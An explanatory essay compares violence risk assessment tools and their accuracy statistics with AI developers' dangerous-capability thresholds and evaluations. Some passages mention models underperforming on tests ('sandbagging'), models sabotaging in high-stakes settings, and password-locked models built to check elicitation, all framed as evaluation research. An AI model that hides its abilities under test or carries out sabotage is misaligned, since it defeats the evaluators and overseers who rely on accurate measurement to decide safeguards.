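# What violence risk assessment teaches about dangerous capability thresholds for AI models

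## What are violence risk instruments and capability thresholds, and how far are they alike?

A violence risk instrument is a structured way of estimating how likely a person is to be violent. Psychologists and psychiatrists complete it from files, interviews or both. Courts, parole boards and secure hospitals use the result to help decide whom to detain or release. Douglas, Pugh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk assessment tools in criminal justice and forensic psychiatry*, put the number of such tools at more than 200.

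A capability threshold is a newer tool, used for artificial intelligence (AI). The companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for abilities that could cause severe harm or help someone cause it, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. These tests are usually called dangerous-capability evaluations. The threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by the company or by a law, at which a model needs stronger safeguards or restricted access. In some cases the company may not release the model at all.

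With both violence risk instruments and capability thresholds, someone gathers evidence about a person or AI model that may be dangerous, reduces it to a score or level, and uses the result to help make a decision where a mistake in either direction could be serious. Since the early 1990s, researchers have compared violence risk scores with what people went on to do, and they have learned a good deal about how the scores go wrong. People who evaluate AI models have no comparable record. How much they can learn from violence risk assessment depends on how the instruments and the thresholds work.

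### The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide

Clinicians use the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) more than most other instruments of its type. Harris, Rice and Quinsey built it from the histories of 618 Canadian men who had faced serious charges (*Violent recidivism of mentally disordered offenders*, 1993). About half had been patients at a maximum-security hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario, and the others had gone there only for assessment. The follow-up lasted an average of 6.8 years after discharge (Rossegger, Endrass and colleagues, *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide*, 2014), and in that time 31% of the men received a new charge or conviction for a violent offence.

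The developers then looked for characteristics that correlated with reoffending and kept twelve. Each earns points according to how far the reoffending rate of the men who had it differed from the whole group's average. The State of Tennessee's *Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG)*, a form for staff to complete within 60 days of a person's admission, lists the items and points. Four items concern a man's background: whether he lived with both parents to the age of 16, his behaviour at elementary school, his history with alcohol, and whether he ever married. Five concern crime: his nonviolent record, any failure on an earlier conditional release, his age at the offence that led to the assessment, how badly he injured the victim, and whether any victim was female. The last three are clinical: personality disorder, schizophrenia, and a score on the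 Psychopathy Checklist, a separate rating scale that can add as many as 12 points.

Some of the weights look odd. Killing the victim takes two points off a man's score, causing only slight injuries adds two, and a diagnosis of schizophrenia takes off three. The weights reflect what correlated with reoffending among these 618 men, and an assessor can add them up without a theory of violence.

A hypothetical man of 24 would score 21 in the following case. He did not grow up with both parents (+3), had moderate trouble at school (+2) and some alcohol problems (+1), and never married (+1). He has a record of nonviolent offences (+3) and once broke the terms of his parole (+3). His age adds 2. His victim was a man (+1) who needed treatment but no hospital stay (+1). He has a personality disorder (+3), no schizophrenia (+1) and a middling psychopathy score (0). If he had committed the same offence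 at 40, the age item would have been −5 instead of +2, and his total would have been 14.

The total places him in one of nine risk bins, each with a reoffending rate from the development sample. Rossegger and colleagues reproduce the figures:

| Bin | VRAG score | Share of the 618 men | Reoffended violently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −22 or lower | 1.8% | 0% |
| 2 | −21 to −15 | 11.5% | 8% |
| 3 | −14 to −8 | 16.3% | 12% |
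| 4 | −7 to −1 | 18.0% | 17% |
| 5 | 0 to +6 | 18.8% | 35% |
| 6 | +7 to +13 | 15.5% | 44% |
| 7 | +14 to +20 | 12.0% | 55% |
| 8 | +21 to +27 | 4.7% | 76% |
| 9 | +28 or higher | 1.5% | 100% |

At 24, the invented man falls in bin 8, which has a reoffending rate of 76%. At 40, he would have fallen in bin 7, with a rate of 55%. The rates for the extreme bins deserve some caution. The top bin's 100% comes from about nine men, all of whom reoffended, and that is too small a sample to justify telling a court that another man in that bin is certain to reoffend.

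Tennessee's form omits the percentages and groups scores as low (−8 and below), medium (−7 to 13) or high (14 and above). The high category therefore covers bins with rates from 55% to 100%. Under the form's instructions, assessors give women no category, because research has not supported the VRAG's validity for them.

The VRAG is an actuarial instrument, which means that it combines fixed items by a fixed rule and gives each score a probability based on past cases. The Static-99 is also actuarial. According to the California Megan's Law Website's *Static-99R*, it estimates the chance of a new sexual or violent conviction for adult men who have been charged with or convicted of a sexual offence against a child or a non-consenting adult. Simon Fraser University's *HCR-20 (Version 3)* describes the HCR-20 as the most commonly used violence risk instrument in the world. It uses structured professional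 judgement, in which an assessor rates a set list of 20 factors and then judges the risk without a formula that fixes the result.

Such assessments inform decisions at almost every stage of a criminal or psychiatric case. Douglas and colleagues mention sentencing, parole, monitoring after release, and the detention and discharge of psychiatric patients. Canada and New Zealand have also used them to justify holding people indefinitely after their sentences end, as the United Kingdom did until 2012. Australian law requires them. The 2013 lecture *Throwing Away the Key* cites a Queensland act under which a court deciding on such detention for a sex offender must consider reports from two psychiatrists, and a New South Wales act that directs the court to the results of "any statistical or other assessment".

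### Measuring accuracy

In a hypothetical example, an instrument sorts 100 prisoners into a high-risk group and the rest. All 100 go free, and researchers record who commits a violent offence in the next five years.

| | Later violent | Not later violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Cleared | 6 | 64 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of the whole group that has the outcome, which here is 20%. The 16 people the instrument flagged who harmed nobody are false positives, or false alarms. The six it cleared who became violent are false negatives, or misses.

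*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the test flags, here 14 out of 20, or 70%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it clears, here 64 out of 80, or 80%. Both are calculated from what people went on to do, which a parole board doesn't know when it decides. The board knows only whether the test flagged someone, so it needs the two predictive values. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who are true cases, here 14 out of 30, or 47%. The *negative predictive value* is the share of cleared people who are non-cases, here 64 out of 70, or 91%. This instrument therefore flags most of the people who become violent, even though more than half of the people it flags do not.

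All of these figures are for a single *cutoff*, the score at which the decision changes. If the board raises the cutoff, fewer harmless people stay in prison, but more violent people go free. Researchers use the *area under the curve*, or AUC, to describe an instrument across all cutoffs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

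The AUC can be calculated from the table. Pairing each of the 20 violent people with each of the 80 others makes 1,600 pairs. In 896 of them (14 × 64), only the violent person has the flag, and in 96 (6 × 16), only the other person does. The remaining 608 are ties, which count as half each. The AUC is therefore (896 + 304) / 1,600, or 0.75.

AUC measures *discrimination*, which is how well scores rank those who later have the outcome above those who do not. It does not measure *calibration*, which is how closely stated probabilities match the frequencies later observed. *Selecting a risk assessment tool to use in practice* (Fazel and Wolf, 2018) gives the example of a tool that predicts a 20% chance of self-harm for its high-risk group when only 10% of the group later harm themselves. If someone halved every percentage in the VRAG's table of bins, the ranking of the men and the AUC would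 stay the same, but every court that relied on a percentage would be given one half as large. When Rossegger and colleagues applied the VRAG to offenders in Zurich, it ranked them fairly well but overstated the risk in most bins.

### How a capability threshold works

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Both apply to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. A model at the Critical level opens a new route with no ready precedent. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

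In biology, a model is High if, compared with the tools of 2021, it gives "novice" users, people with a basic technical background, meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole process of making one without human intervention. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. The restriction on a Critical model starts during development, which OpenAI is to halt until it has specified adequate safeguards.

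Neither definition is a test score, so someone has to judge from test results whether a model meets it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document, describes how. Before deployment, OpenAI runs a set of tests that stand in for the real danger, and it fixes in advance the levels of performance that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. Low results on some of these tests can help rule out a crossing. After a high result, which does not prove a crossing, OpenAI turns to further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour and studies by outside evaluators. The final determination is a "holistic judgment". An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards the model needs, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. The procedure therefore uses scores more like the HCR-20 than the VRAG.

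A model's test results depend heavily on *elicitation*, the effort made in testing to bring out the most the model can do. Better prompts or added tools may reveal an ability that the first round missed, so OpenAI treats the result of a single round as a lower bound. It has also treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it, which is like a parole board holding every prisoner it cannot show to be low risk.

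Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold table of its own. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and the policy's web page, which Anthropic last updated on 2 December, still lists no later version. In place of the fixed safety levels of earlier versions, the table pairs each threshold with a claim for which a developer should make a strong argument. (A model's weights, which appear in the first row, are the numbers that make it up. Anyone who steals them can run it without the developer's safeguards.)

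| Threshold | What meets it | What a developer should argue |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons with catastrophic potential | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe, through the product or stolen weights |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | The model can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | The same, for threat actors in general |
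| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | The model has enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of automation | Neither state-backed users nor company insiders gain significant help towards catastrophe, and models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

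The last column holds recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic lists its own plans separately and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally, arguing that if a careful developer stopped alone, careless ones would set the pace. This weakens the thresholds considerably, because a threshold in the full sense changes what the developer must do, and this column describes what Anthropic thinks every developer should do.

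California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for a similar document. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both the Californian and the European rules.

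### From score to capability, and from capability to harm

A VRAG score supports a single inference, from twelve facts about a man to whether he will be violent in the years after his release. Researchers can check that inference by waiting to see what he does. The VRAG has no item for whether he is *able* to hurt someone, because almost any adult is.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do now, whereas the VRAG is used on people who are assumed to be capable of violence. Forecasting harm from the evaluation requires inferring the model's capability from its score, and then inferring harm in the world from that capability. Either inference can be wrong even when the other is right.

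A model's test score may overstate its capability. For example, a model may answer written questions about virology well but be of little use to a novice at a laboratory bench. A score may also understate capability, because the testers did too little to elicit it or because the model performed differently under test than in real use, which OpenAI's framework calls "sandbagging". Experiments such as uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help, can at least address these doubts, but the judgement is still not easy. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessments than the company would like.

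Whether a model's capability leads to harm depends on many things that tests of the model don't cover. Somebody has to want to cause harm, get access to the model and get past its safeguards, and then their plan has to work. OpenAI has noted, for example, that someone trying to build a nuclear weapon would still have to find fissile material and specialised equipment, whatever information a model provided. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. A model that poses a small risk behind good safeguards can therefore pose a large one if someone steals its weights.

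In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both findings can be true because the first concerns harm and the second capability. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (filing quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). Anthropic assessed, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold. Violence risk assessment has no exact equivalent to this decision, which resembles a hospital moving a whole ward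 to higher security because of the patients it expects next year.

The statistics of the 2×2 table suit the first inference much better than the second. For the first, the columns would be "has the capability" and "lacks it", and evaluators could fill them in, with some effort, by testing harder or by watching what users later manage to do. The second would need columns for "led to severe harm" and "did not". No model has yet caused severe harm as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines it, and the framework itself mentions the need to guard against "harms that have never been realized". With no true cases, sensitivity is undefined. Calibration can't be checked either, because "High" doesn't come with a percentage to compare with later events, as a VRAG bin does.

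In Anthropic's table, the row on sabotage by the model itself is the most like the VRAG, because the model being tested would also be the one doing the harm. Anthropic suggests that developers gather evidence here about the model's propensity to deceive as well as its ability. For weapons and most cyberattacks, the person who would do the harm is a user no evaluator has met.

### Where the two differ most

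Research on violence risk tools has far more cases to draw on than AI capability testing does. One review that Fazel and Wolf cite pooled 68 studies of these tools, with 25,980 participants. The leading AI companies have tested a few dozen frontier models. Many of these are successive versions of one another, so they are hardly independent cases.

The lack of outcome data is a worse problem. Fazel and Wolf advise that a study validating an instrument should include at least 100 people who had the outcome. Violence is common enough among released offenders for researchers to meet that standard with a large sample and years of follow-up. Nobody can meet it for AI catastrophes, because that would require at least 100 of them.

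Errors in the two fields differ in the kind and scale of harm they cause. A false alarm about a prisoner may keep him locked up for years, which is why courts and ethicists demand strong evidence. A false alarm about a model delays a product, which hurts the developer and the people who would have used it. A prisoner released in error endangers the people he meets, but wrongly releasing a model can do more harm because it may reach millions of users in a day.

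AI evaluators have one large advantage over psychologists, which is that they can repeat a test on identical subjects. A psychologist assesses one person with one past, and cannot repeat his release under the same conditions to see how often he reoffends. A developer can copy a model exactly and run it thousands of times on the same task, with and without safeguards, and test it again when new tools appear. This makes the inference from score to capability easier to study than almost anything in forensic psychiatry. It helps much less with the inference from capability to harm, because harm also depends on the people who will use the model, whom the developer cannot copy.

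## How well do risk scores separate those who become violent from those who do not?

Risk scores separate the two groups moderately well. The better-studied instruments have AUCs of about 0.7, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Researchers have found roughly this figure since at least 2012, with different instruments and in different countries.

### The validation studies

*Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of people leaving secure psychiatric hospitals. The studies tested 36 tools on 10,460 people in 12 rich countries. For violent reoffending, only four tools had enough independent tests on reasonably large samples for the reviewers to pool the results. The pooled AUCs were 0.64 for the Static-99, 0.69 for both the VRAG and the second version of the HCR-20, and 0.72 for the H10, the ten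 HCR-20 items about a person's history. The confidence intervals overlap, so these figures don't show which tool is best. But if the H10 ranks people about as well as the full HCR-20, the other ten items probably add little to the ranking.

AUCs in individual studies varied much more, from 0.39, which is worse than chance, to 0.86. Nineteen of the 50 studies had fewer than 100 participants, and some of the small ones found that the tools did no better than chance.

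Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias. They used a strict checklist from general medicine, on which one bad answer can be enough to mark down a whole study. But the most common failing, not reporting calibration, was serious. Only one study reported it, and 41 reported only the AUC. Researchers therefore know roughly how well these tools rank people, but much less about how many mistakes a hospital would make by acting on the scores.

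Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, partly solved this problem by asking the researchers who ran earlier studies for the missing counts. Their review covers 73 samples and about 24,800 people, 24% of whom offended over an average of four years.

| What the tools predict | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
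|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent offending | 0.72 | 92% | 36% | 41% | 91% |
| Sexual offending | 0.74 | 88% | 34% | 23% | 93% |
| Any offending | 0.66 | 41% | 80% | 52% | 76% |

For violent and sexual offending, the reviewers counted anyone rated moderate or high risk as flagged. This low cutoff explains why the tools flagged nearly everyone who became violent but cleared only 36% of those who did not. The bottom row differs so much largely because its cutoff was higher. About half of its samples used the Psychopathy Checklist, where only people who scored above 30 counted as high risk.

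Of the people the violence tools flagged, 41% were later violent, compared with 9% of those the tools cleared. Detaining everyone flagged would therefore mean detaining about two people for each offence prevented. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the tools were good at identifying low-risk people, but that courts and hospitals should not use them as the only basis for detention or release.

The figures have barely changed since the 2012 review. Au, Naeem and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review of the Predictive Validity of the VRAG-R*, pooled studies of the VRAG's 2013 revision, which uses only one part of the Psychopathy Checklist instead of the full score. Across 15 studies and 3,932 people, the AUC was 0.72 for violent reoffending and 0.65 for sexual reoffending. None of these studies could have been in the 2012 review, so the agreement between the two reviews is fairly good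 evidence that the figure is stable. The figure may be slightly too high, because Au and colleagues found signs that small studies with poor results were not published. They also rated all 15 studies at high risk of bias, and only two reported a calibration test.

Some researchers call this limit a "glass ceiling", a term that appears in *Predictive accuracy of the Violence Risk Assessment Checklist for Youth*. A newer Swedish tool, FoVOx, seems to have reached it too. FoVOx estimates the risk of violent reoffending from 12 routine facts about a patient, and its AUC was 0.77 among the people whose records its designers used to build it. Sivak, Forsman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, tested it on 767 patients who left forensic care between 2014 and 2023. The AUC was 0.69 for reoffending within 12 months and 0.71 within 24. Their updated version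 had an AUC of 0.77, but this was again measured on the patients they had used to build it, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

### Predicting the next 24 hours

The best results come from hospital wards. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence in forensic psychiatric hospitals* (Ramesh, Igoumenou and colleagues, 2020) compared two short checklists that predict violence within 24 hours, the Brøset Violence Checklist and the Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression, with seven tools for longer periods. The median AUC was 0.83 for the checklists and 0.68 for the longer-term tools.

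The checklists' better results are more likely to come from what they measure than from the near future being easier to predict. Ogonah and colleagues found no difference in AUC between forecasts of up to a year, one to five years, and more than five years. The checklists have six or seven items each, mostly about features of a patient that change from day to day, while most of the VRAG's items are fixed facts about the patient's past. The choice of outcome may also matter, because Ramesh and colleagues point out that some studies counted verbal aggression as well as physical violence, which could have inflated the checklists' results.

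The 0.83 also comes from only ten samples, and only six of those had enough detail for the reviewers to work out error rates. In those six, sensitivity was 59%, with a confidence interval from 29% to 83%, and specificity was 99%. About 24% of these patients were violent, so a test with those error rates would have a positive predictive value of about 95%, but the median reported was only 36%. The two values differ because the reviewers estimated sensitivity and specificity with a statistical model but took the predictive value as a median across samples that differed enormously. Neither predictive value is reliable enough for a hospital to use in planning.

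### What an AUC of 0.70 means in use

Suppose that the scores of people who become violent form a bell curve, that the scores of everyone else form another of the same width, and that the violent group's curve sits further to the right. The AUC then depends only on the gap between the two averages. If the gap is *d* standard deviations, the difference between a random score from each group has an average of *d* and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

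AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. For an AUC of 0.70, *d* / √2 has to be 0.52, so *d* is 0.74.

A gap of 0.74 standard deviations between the two groups' average scores leaves a lot of overlap. Nearly a quarter of the people who never become violent score above the average violent person. A parole board that wants to flag 80% of the people who will become violent has to put the cutoff 0.84 standard deviations below the violent group's average, which is 0.10 below the nonviolent group's average. It would then clear only 46% of the people who never become violent. In a group of 100 prisoners, 20 of whom will become violent, it would flag 16 of the 20 and 43 of the other 80.

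The same calculation for other AUCs gives the following results:

| AUC | Gap in standard deviations | Others cleared, if the cutoff catches 80% of the violent | Violent people caught, if the cutoff clears 90% of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.51 | 37% | 22% |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 46% | 29% |
| 0.72 | 0.82 | 49% | 32% |
| 0.83 | 1.35 | 69% | 53% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 93% | 85% |

Researchers argue over differences between instruments, such as an AUC of 0.70 against 0.72, that change the error rates by about three percentage points. Bell curves only approximate real scores, but the approximation can be close. At an AUC of 0.71, it implies that a cutoff catching 90% of reoffenders will clear 31% of the others. Sivak and colleagues found 35% for FoVOx at 24 months.

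### One AUC, many error rates

The FoVOx study also shows that an AUC is a poor guide to the errors a tool will make at a particular cutoff. The tool gives each patient a probability of violent reoffending, and Sivak and colleagues tried two cutoffs. When they flagged everyone with a probability of at least 5%, they identified 90% of the patients who violently reoffended within 24 months, but they also flagged 65% of those who did not. With a cutoff of 20%, they flagged only 22% of the reoffenders and 7% of the other patients. The AUC was 0.71 in both cases. If a hospital detained every flagged patient, it would hold most of the non-reoffenders at the lower cutoff and release most of the reoffenders at the higher one.

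The VRAG's own development sample gives a similar result. Based on the reoffending rates in its nine bins, a cutoff of 7 would have flagged 60% of the men who reoffended and cleared 78% of those who did not. A cutoff of 14 would have flagged 38% and cleared 91%. In *The key role of base rates*, Weber, Schnyder and colleagues (2025) found seven VRAG studies with usable error rates. Two used a cutoff of 7 and two used a cutoff of 14.

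Weber and colleagues compared the VRAG with three other tools: the Static-99R, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), and the Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment (ODARA). The median AUCs of all four were between 0.68 and 0.71. Their error rates were much further apart:

| Tool | What it predicts | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-99R | Sexual offending | 46% | 86% |
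| VRAG | Violent offending | 62% | 70% |
| LSI-R | Any offending | 64% | 57% |
| ODARA | Violence against a partner | 82% | 61% |

Some of this spread is probably due to chance, since each row comes from only five to seven samples. The confidence interval for the Static-99R's sensitivity, for example, runs from 26% to 69%. The spread is also partly deliberate, because the ODARA's designers made it as a screening tool for frontline workers, for whom missing a dangerous partner is a worse mistake than a false alarm.

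Two tools can have the same AUC and opposite strengths. For example, tool A might give a high score to half of the people who will be violent and the same low score to everyone else, while tool B gives a low score to half of the harmless people and the same high score to everyone else. Both have an AUC of 0.75. Tool A never flags a harmless person but misses half of the violent people, so someone who wants to prove that a person is dangerous needs tool A. Someone who wants to rule danger out needs tool B, which misses no violent people but flags half of the harmless ones. The AUC does not show which one to use, because it averages over every possible cutoff, including many that nobody would use.

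### Discrimination in capability evaluations

Fazel and colleagues warn against comparing violence instruments with diagnostic tests in medicine. A diagnostic test looks for a condition that is already present, whereas a violence instrument forecasts future behavior. A dangerous-capability evaluation is closer to a diagnostic test when its score is used to infer what a model can do, because the model either can or can't guide a novice through a procedure on the day of the test. Decades of work on forecasting violence have produced AUCs of about 0.7, but there is no obvious reason why that ceiling should apply to measuring capability, and evaluators may be able to do much better. Inferring harm from capability is closer to forecasting violence.

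To measure discrimination, evaluators would need some models that have the capability, some that lack it, and a way to tell them apart without using the test itself. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a paper of practical advice from AI evaluation practitioners, recommends thresholds clear enough for experts to agree whether a model has crossed them. Without such agreement, evaluators have no right answers to compare the scores with.

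Even with clear thresholds, a small number of models makes the AUC estimate imprecise. Suppose evaluators test ten capable models and ten incapable ones and get an AUC of 0.70. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.93, so the test could be useless or excellent. That calculation also treats the models as independent, but successive versions of the same model are not independent.

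A high AUC could also mislead, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. A developer might have 20 models, each better than the last at everything, of which only the latest five could help someone make a biological weapon. A crossword test would rank those five highest and so have a perfect AUC of 1.0, even though it has nothing to do with biology. The developer would discover this only when a model broke the pattern. For example, a small model trained specially for laboratory work might be dangerous but bad at crosswords.

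Evaluators can also inflate a test's AUC by including very weak models, which any test will rank at the bottom. Leaving out hard cases has a similar effect in violence research. Fazel and colleagues divided the odds that a tool flags a violent person by the odds that it flags a non-violent one. For the violence tools this ratio was about 6, and it rose to about 17 when they left out everyone at moderate risk, though the tools were no better. With a capability threshold, the hardest cases are the models close to it, which are the ones a developer most needs to classify correctly.

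Tests can also *saturate*, meaning that models all score at or near the maximum. If every model gets full marks, every pair is a tie, and because ties count as half, the AUC falls to 0.5. Saturation is especially a problem for a developer that uses low scores to rule out a dangerous capability, as OpenAI does with some of its tests. Once its models reach full marks, the developer can no longer rule the capability out and needs a harder test to learn more. Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to test at the difficulty of the threshold and within some margin of it.

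The way a test is run can also make the ranking less accurate. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a task in which a model has to find and exploit a security flaw. If the task was in the model's training data, the model may remember the solution. If the model can search the internet, it may find a description of the flaw. In either case, a model that can't discover new flaws may get a high score. Cutting off internet access removes the second problem, but real attackers have that access, so a model that would be dangerous in their hands may score too low.

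Evaluators could avoid several of these difficulties by making their own test cases. A developer can train a skill into one copy of a model and out of another. If the copies remain about equally good at everything else, a test that only tracks general ability will give them similar scores, and a test of the skill should tell them apart. The developer can also train a copy to perform the skill badly unless the prompt contains a password. The developer can then use the password to confirm that the skill is there, while evaluators without the password find out whether their elicitation would have uncovered the skill.

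Models deliberately trained to have or lack a skill are imperfect substitutes for ordinarily trained ones. A skill deliberately trained into a model may be easier to detect than one it picked up in ordinary training, and a skill the developer tried to remove may remain. Even so, these models would let evaluators fill in a 2×2 table comparing what scores indicate about a model's capabilities with what it can actually do. Dangerous-capability evaluations currently have no established sensitivity or specificity to compare with FoVOx's 90% and 35%. Gekker and colleagues offer their guidelines as practitioners' advice and leave experimental validation to future work.

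Measuring a test's accuracy well would take many models. If a test flagged all 20 capable models it was given, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it misses fewer than one capable model in 100, evaluators would need to test about 300 capable models without a miss, and more if those models were closely related.

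## Does the same score mean the same probability in a new setting?

The same score often means a different probability in a new setting. Of the Canadian men in the VRAG's development sample who scored between 14 and 20, 55% went on to reoffend violently, compared with 32% of men with the same scores in Zurich. Yet the VRAG still ranked the Zurich men by risk about as well as such instruments usually do, with an AUC of 0.72.

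The AUC did not reveal the problem because it depends only on the order of the scores, which would stay the same even if the tool halved every probability. Conversely, a tool that gave everyone in a group the group's base rate as their probability would predict the right number of violent people but have an AUC of only 0.5.

### The VRAG in Zurich and Alberta

Rossegger and colleagues repeated the VRAG's development study as closely as they could. They started with all 465 offenders supervised by Zurich's justice system in August 2000 and could follow 206 men for seven years in the community. Two trained psychologists scored the men without knowing who had reoffended. As in the original Canadian study, the outcome was a new charge or conviction for a violent offence.

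Thirty-seven of the men, or 18%, reoffended, compared with 31% in Canada. The last column below gives the range that has a 95% chance of containing the true rate, given the Zurich data.

| VRAG score | Men in Zurich | Developers' rate | Rate in Zurich | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −21 to −15 | 10 | 8% | 10% | 1–38% |
| −14 to −8 | 22 | 12% | 0% | 0–11% |
| −7 to −1 | 41 | 17% | 10% | 3–22% |
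| 0 to +6 | 41 | 35% | 15% | 6–28% |
| +7 to +13 | 43 | 44% | 19% | 9–32% |
| +14 to +20 | 34 | 55% | 32% | 19–49% |
| +21 to +27 | 8 | 76% | 50% | 20–80% |
| +28 or higher | 7 | 100% | 43% | 14–77% |

Nobody in Zurich scored low enough for the bottom bin, so the study could test only eight of the nine bins. The VRAG failed in five of those eight because the developers' rate was above the interval.

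If the developers' rates had held, about 75 of the 206 men would have reoffended, twice as many as did. When all the developers' rates are halved, each falls inside its interval. This correction was chosen after seeing the results, so it looks better here than it would on new men, but the VRAG's probabilities were clearly about double what they should have been.

The Zurich men scored higher on average than the Canadians, so lower scores don't explain the difference. Record-keeping may explain part of it. Swiss criminal records show a charge only while the investigation is open, so the researchers would have missed charges that prosecutors later dropped. Courts had also ordered therapy for 64% of the men, which may have made some of them less dangerous.

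Other studies have found rates both above and below the developers'. Eight earlier studies that Rossegger and colleagues compared found rates from 29% to 80% for people who scored between 14 and 20. Some followed people for a year and others for about seven. Some counted charges, some counted only convictions, and one asked people what they had done. A probability of violence therefore means little without the period and kind of violence it refers to.

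The revised VRAG did even worse in Alberta, although its developers had also worked in Canada. *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised* (Wirove, Olver and Haag, 2022) covers people whom Alberta's courts had found not criminally responsible because of mental disorder. About half of the men in the tool's development sample had the same verdict. The AUC for violent reoffending within five years was 0.71. But the developers' rates implied that 101 of the 383 people with complete data would reoffend, and only 22 did. The predicted number was 4.6 times the actual number (confidence interval 3.0 to 7.0).

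The developers reported a reoffending rate of 80% for the top bin, but only five of the 27 people in that bin in Alberta reoffended (18.5%). Wirove and colleagues also cite a sample of high-risk sexual offenders in which the top bin's rate was 54%. Including women in the Alberta sample explains little of the gap, because the predicted rate was still 4.2 times the actual rate among men alone. A more likely explanation is that review boards decide when these people leave hospital and under what conditions. If the boards do this well, the high scorers they release will be less dangerous than their scores suggest.

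### Refitting a tool to a new population

Researchers can correct this kind of error if they have enough outcomes from the new population. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, did so with OxRec, a tool built on the records of released Swedish prisoners. They tested it on 9,072 people who had left Dutch prisons and 6,329 on probation. Among the Dutch prisoners, 16% reoffended violently within two years, compared with 21% in Sweden, and OxRec predicted far too many reoffenders. It also ranked people less accurately, with an AUC of 0.68 instead of 0.76.

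OxRec multiplies each of a person's risk factors by a weight and adds up the results. If the sum is *x*, the risk of violent reoffending within two years is:

risk = 1 − *S*^exp(*x*)

*S* is the share of people with a sum of zero who do not reoffend violently in that time. Fazel and colleagues had planned up to four steps, each of which changes more of the tool than the one before:

1. Apply the tool unchanged and compare its predictions with what happened.
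2. If the predictions are wrong, change *S*, the baseline, and keep the weights.
3. If they are still wrong, multiply everyone's sum by a single number. A number below 1 moves high and low risks closer together.
4. If that also fails, estimate the weights again from the new data, which comes close to building a new tool.

They stopped after the third step. For violent reoffending among prisoners, *S* went from 0.68 to 0.78, and the multiplier was 0.76. A person with a sum of 1 has a risk of 65% under the Swedish formula and 41% under the Dutch one. For a sum of 0 the risk falls from 32% to 22%, and for −1 from 13% to 11%. Dividing all the Swedish risks by the same number would therefore have lowered some people's risks too much and others' too little.

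The refitted probabilities matched the Dutch outcomes well, although the researchers checked them on the same people used for the refitting. Refitting did not change how the prisoners ranked, so the AUC stayed at 0.68. Fazel and colleagues also had to choose new cutoffs, because the Swedish ones were no longer useful. Their data included about 1,450 violent reoffenders. They knew of no other risk tool that its users had recalibrated for a new population.

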